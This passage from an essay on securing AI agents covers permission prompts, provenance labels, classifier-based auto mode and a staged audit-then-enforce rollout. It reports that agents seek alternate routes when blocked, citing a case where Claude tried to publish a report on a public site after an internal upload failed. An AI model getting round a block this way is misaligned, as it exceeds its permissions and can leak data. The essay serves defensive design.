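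People do seem to engage with some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, but they have evidently read it. This supports Prudentia's approach of asking the user to endorse a text once (here, the forum thread for steps 5 and 8) instead of asking eight times about `write_file`.

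### Optional protections and blanket exemptions

About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server enable its read-only mode, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. That is low for a simple and effective protection, but many of the other 83% presumably need an agent with write access. The rate is still higher than the uptake of the optional request-forgery defence in the Sails framework.

No comparable figures exist for label checks, so the best evidence on whether people keep an inconvenient default comes from Claude Code's permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule, so the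 share of users with something close to a blanket exemption was either about half or about a quarter. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

Claude Code's prompts interrupted people far more often than Django's automatic escaping did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that many users wrote blanket rules for convenience. People would probably also bypass a label check that stops every write after the agent reads one web page, and in Microsoft's middleware they could do so with a single change to `default_integrity`.

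Despite these figures, even an annoying default seems to protect more people than a setting they have to find. Of Claude Code's users, 38% had neither bypassed permissions nor clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, about twice the share that enables GitHub's read-only mode. The products and protections differ too much for an exact comparison.

Reducing interruptions helps more than asking users to be patient. When Anthropic added a sandbox that let commands run freely within set limits, permission prompts fell by 84%. Its newer auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier that checks each action. In an early test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. In the later experiment with the paid testers' commands, it blocked 89%. While auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest exemptions, including rules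 that allow any Python command, but keeps narrow ones.

A classifier lacks the certainty of a fixed rule and some information that labels could supply. To prevent planted text from misleading its classifier, Anthropic doesn't show it any tool results, and acknowledges that the classifier therefore can't distinguish a value the agent found in a query result from one it made up. A provenance label could show where the value came from without exposing the classifier to the text.

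### The case for opt-in labeling

Microsoft advises against using FIDES when all inputs come from one trusted source and all outputs go to one trusted destination, when the agent has no privileged tools, or when the developer is building a prototype. Opt-in labeling is reasonable in all three situations.

An agent that reads only a company's own price database and writes only to its internal reports has no outside text to guard against, so every block would be a false alarm. An agent without consequential tools can still give a wrong answer, but labeling would only add overhead because there are no consequential actions to check. A prototype may exist for a week and handle invented data, and its developer needs to find out whether the idea works.

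The case against default-on labeling is strongest for existing applications. If a routine update introduced single-label checks, which kept an agent from completing so many of its AgentDojo tasks, much of a business's automated work could stop. Its developers might restore the old behavior with a blanket exemption or stay on the old version and miss later security fixes. Needless prompts also teach users to approve without reading, which could make them less careful with the prompts that matter.

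The first three arguments depend on conditions that can change without anyone reconsidering the decision. For example, the company might add customer comments to its price database, or someone might give the question-answering agent a tool for sending email. Under opt-in labeling, whoever makes the change has to remember that the agent has no protection. If labeling is on by default, the developer of the closed system writes one exemption, which a reviewer can find later. Default-on labeling hardly affects an agent without consequential tools, because there is nothing to block, and the labels are already in place when someone adds the email tool.

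The argument about existing applications is harder to answer. It is a good reason for a framework not to start blocking suddenly, but a gradual change can avoid most of the damage.

### Audit first, then enforce

The first stage is to label everything without blocking any calls. Developers can do this in Microsoft's middleware by setting `enable_policy_enforcement=False`, then read the audit log to see which calls the policy would have stopped. For the release session, the log would list eight writes, six of them unrelated to the forum thread. The team could then keep the thread in a variable, move the unrelated writes earlier or use a separate session. Prototypes can stay in this mode with little downside.

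Labels don't protect an agent in audit-only mode, so that stage needs an end date. The log can also be misleading, because an agent that would have stopped at the first blocked call continues and may generate entries that would never occur under enforcement.

In the second stage, the framework enforces the rules, starting with the actions that could do the most harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when someone denies a request, so developers should turn on the rules for equivalent actions together. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. If a team enforces the rule on `write_file` but leaves shell commands for later, a blocked agent may write the file through the shell.

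For the worst actions, a firm block is safer than a prompt that a tired user will approve. In auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In the third stage, developers replace broad exemptions with specific ones. A hypothetical framework might require this form:

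```
exempt(
    source="build_log",
    sink="write_file",
    reason="Only the build server can write to this log",
    reviewer="Ana",
    expires="2027-06-01",
)
```

The exemption covers one source and one sink, so approving the build log doesn't also approve web pages. The framework can refuse a wildcard in either field, much as auto mode sets aside rules that allow any Python command. If several teams request the same exemption, the label or the rule is probably wrong, and the framework's developers should correct it for everyone.

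Anthropic introduced auto mode gradually too. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, but users who had set their own default kept that setting. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. A framework could introduce label checks similarly, enforcing them for new agents and keeping existing agents in audit-only mode until their developers have read the logs.
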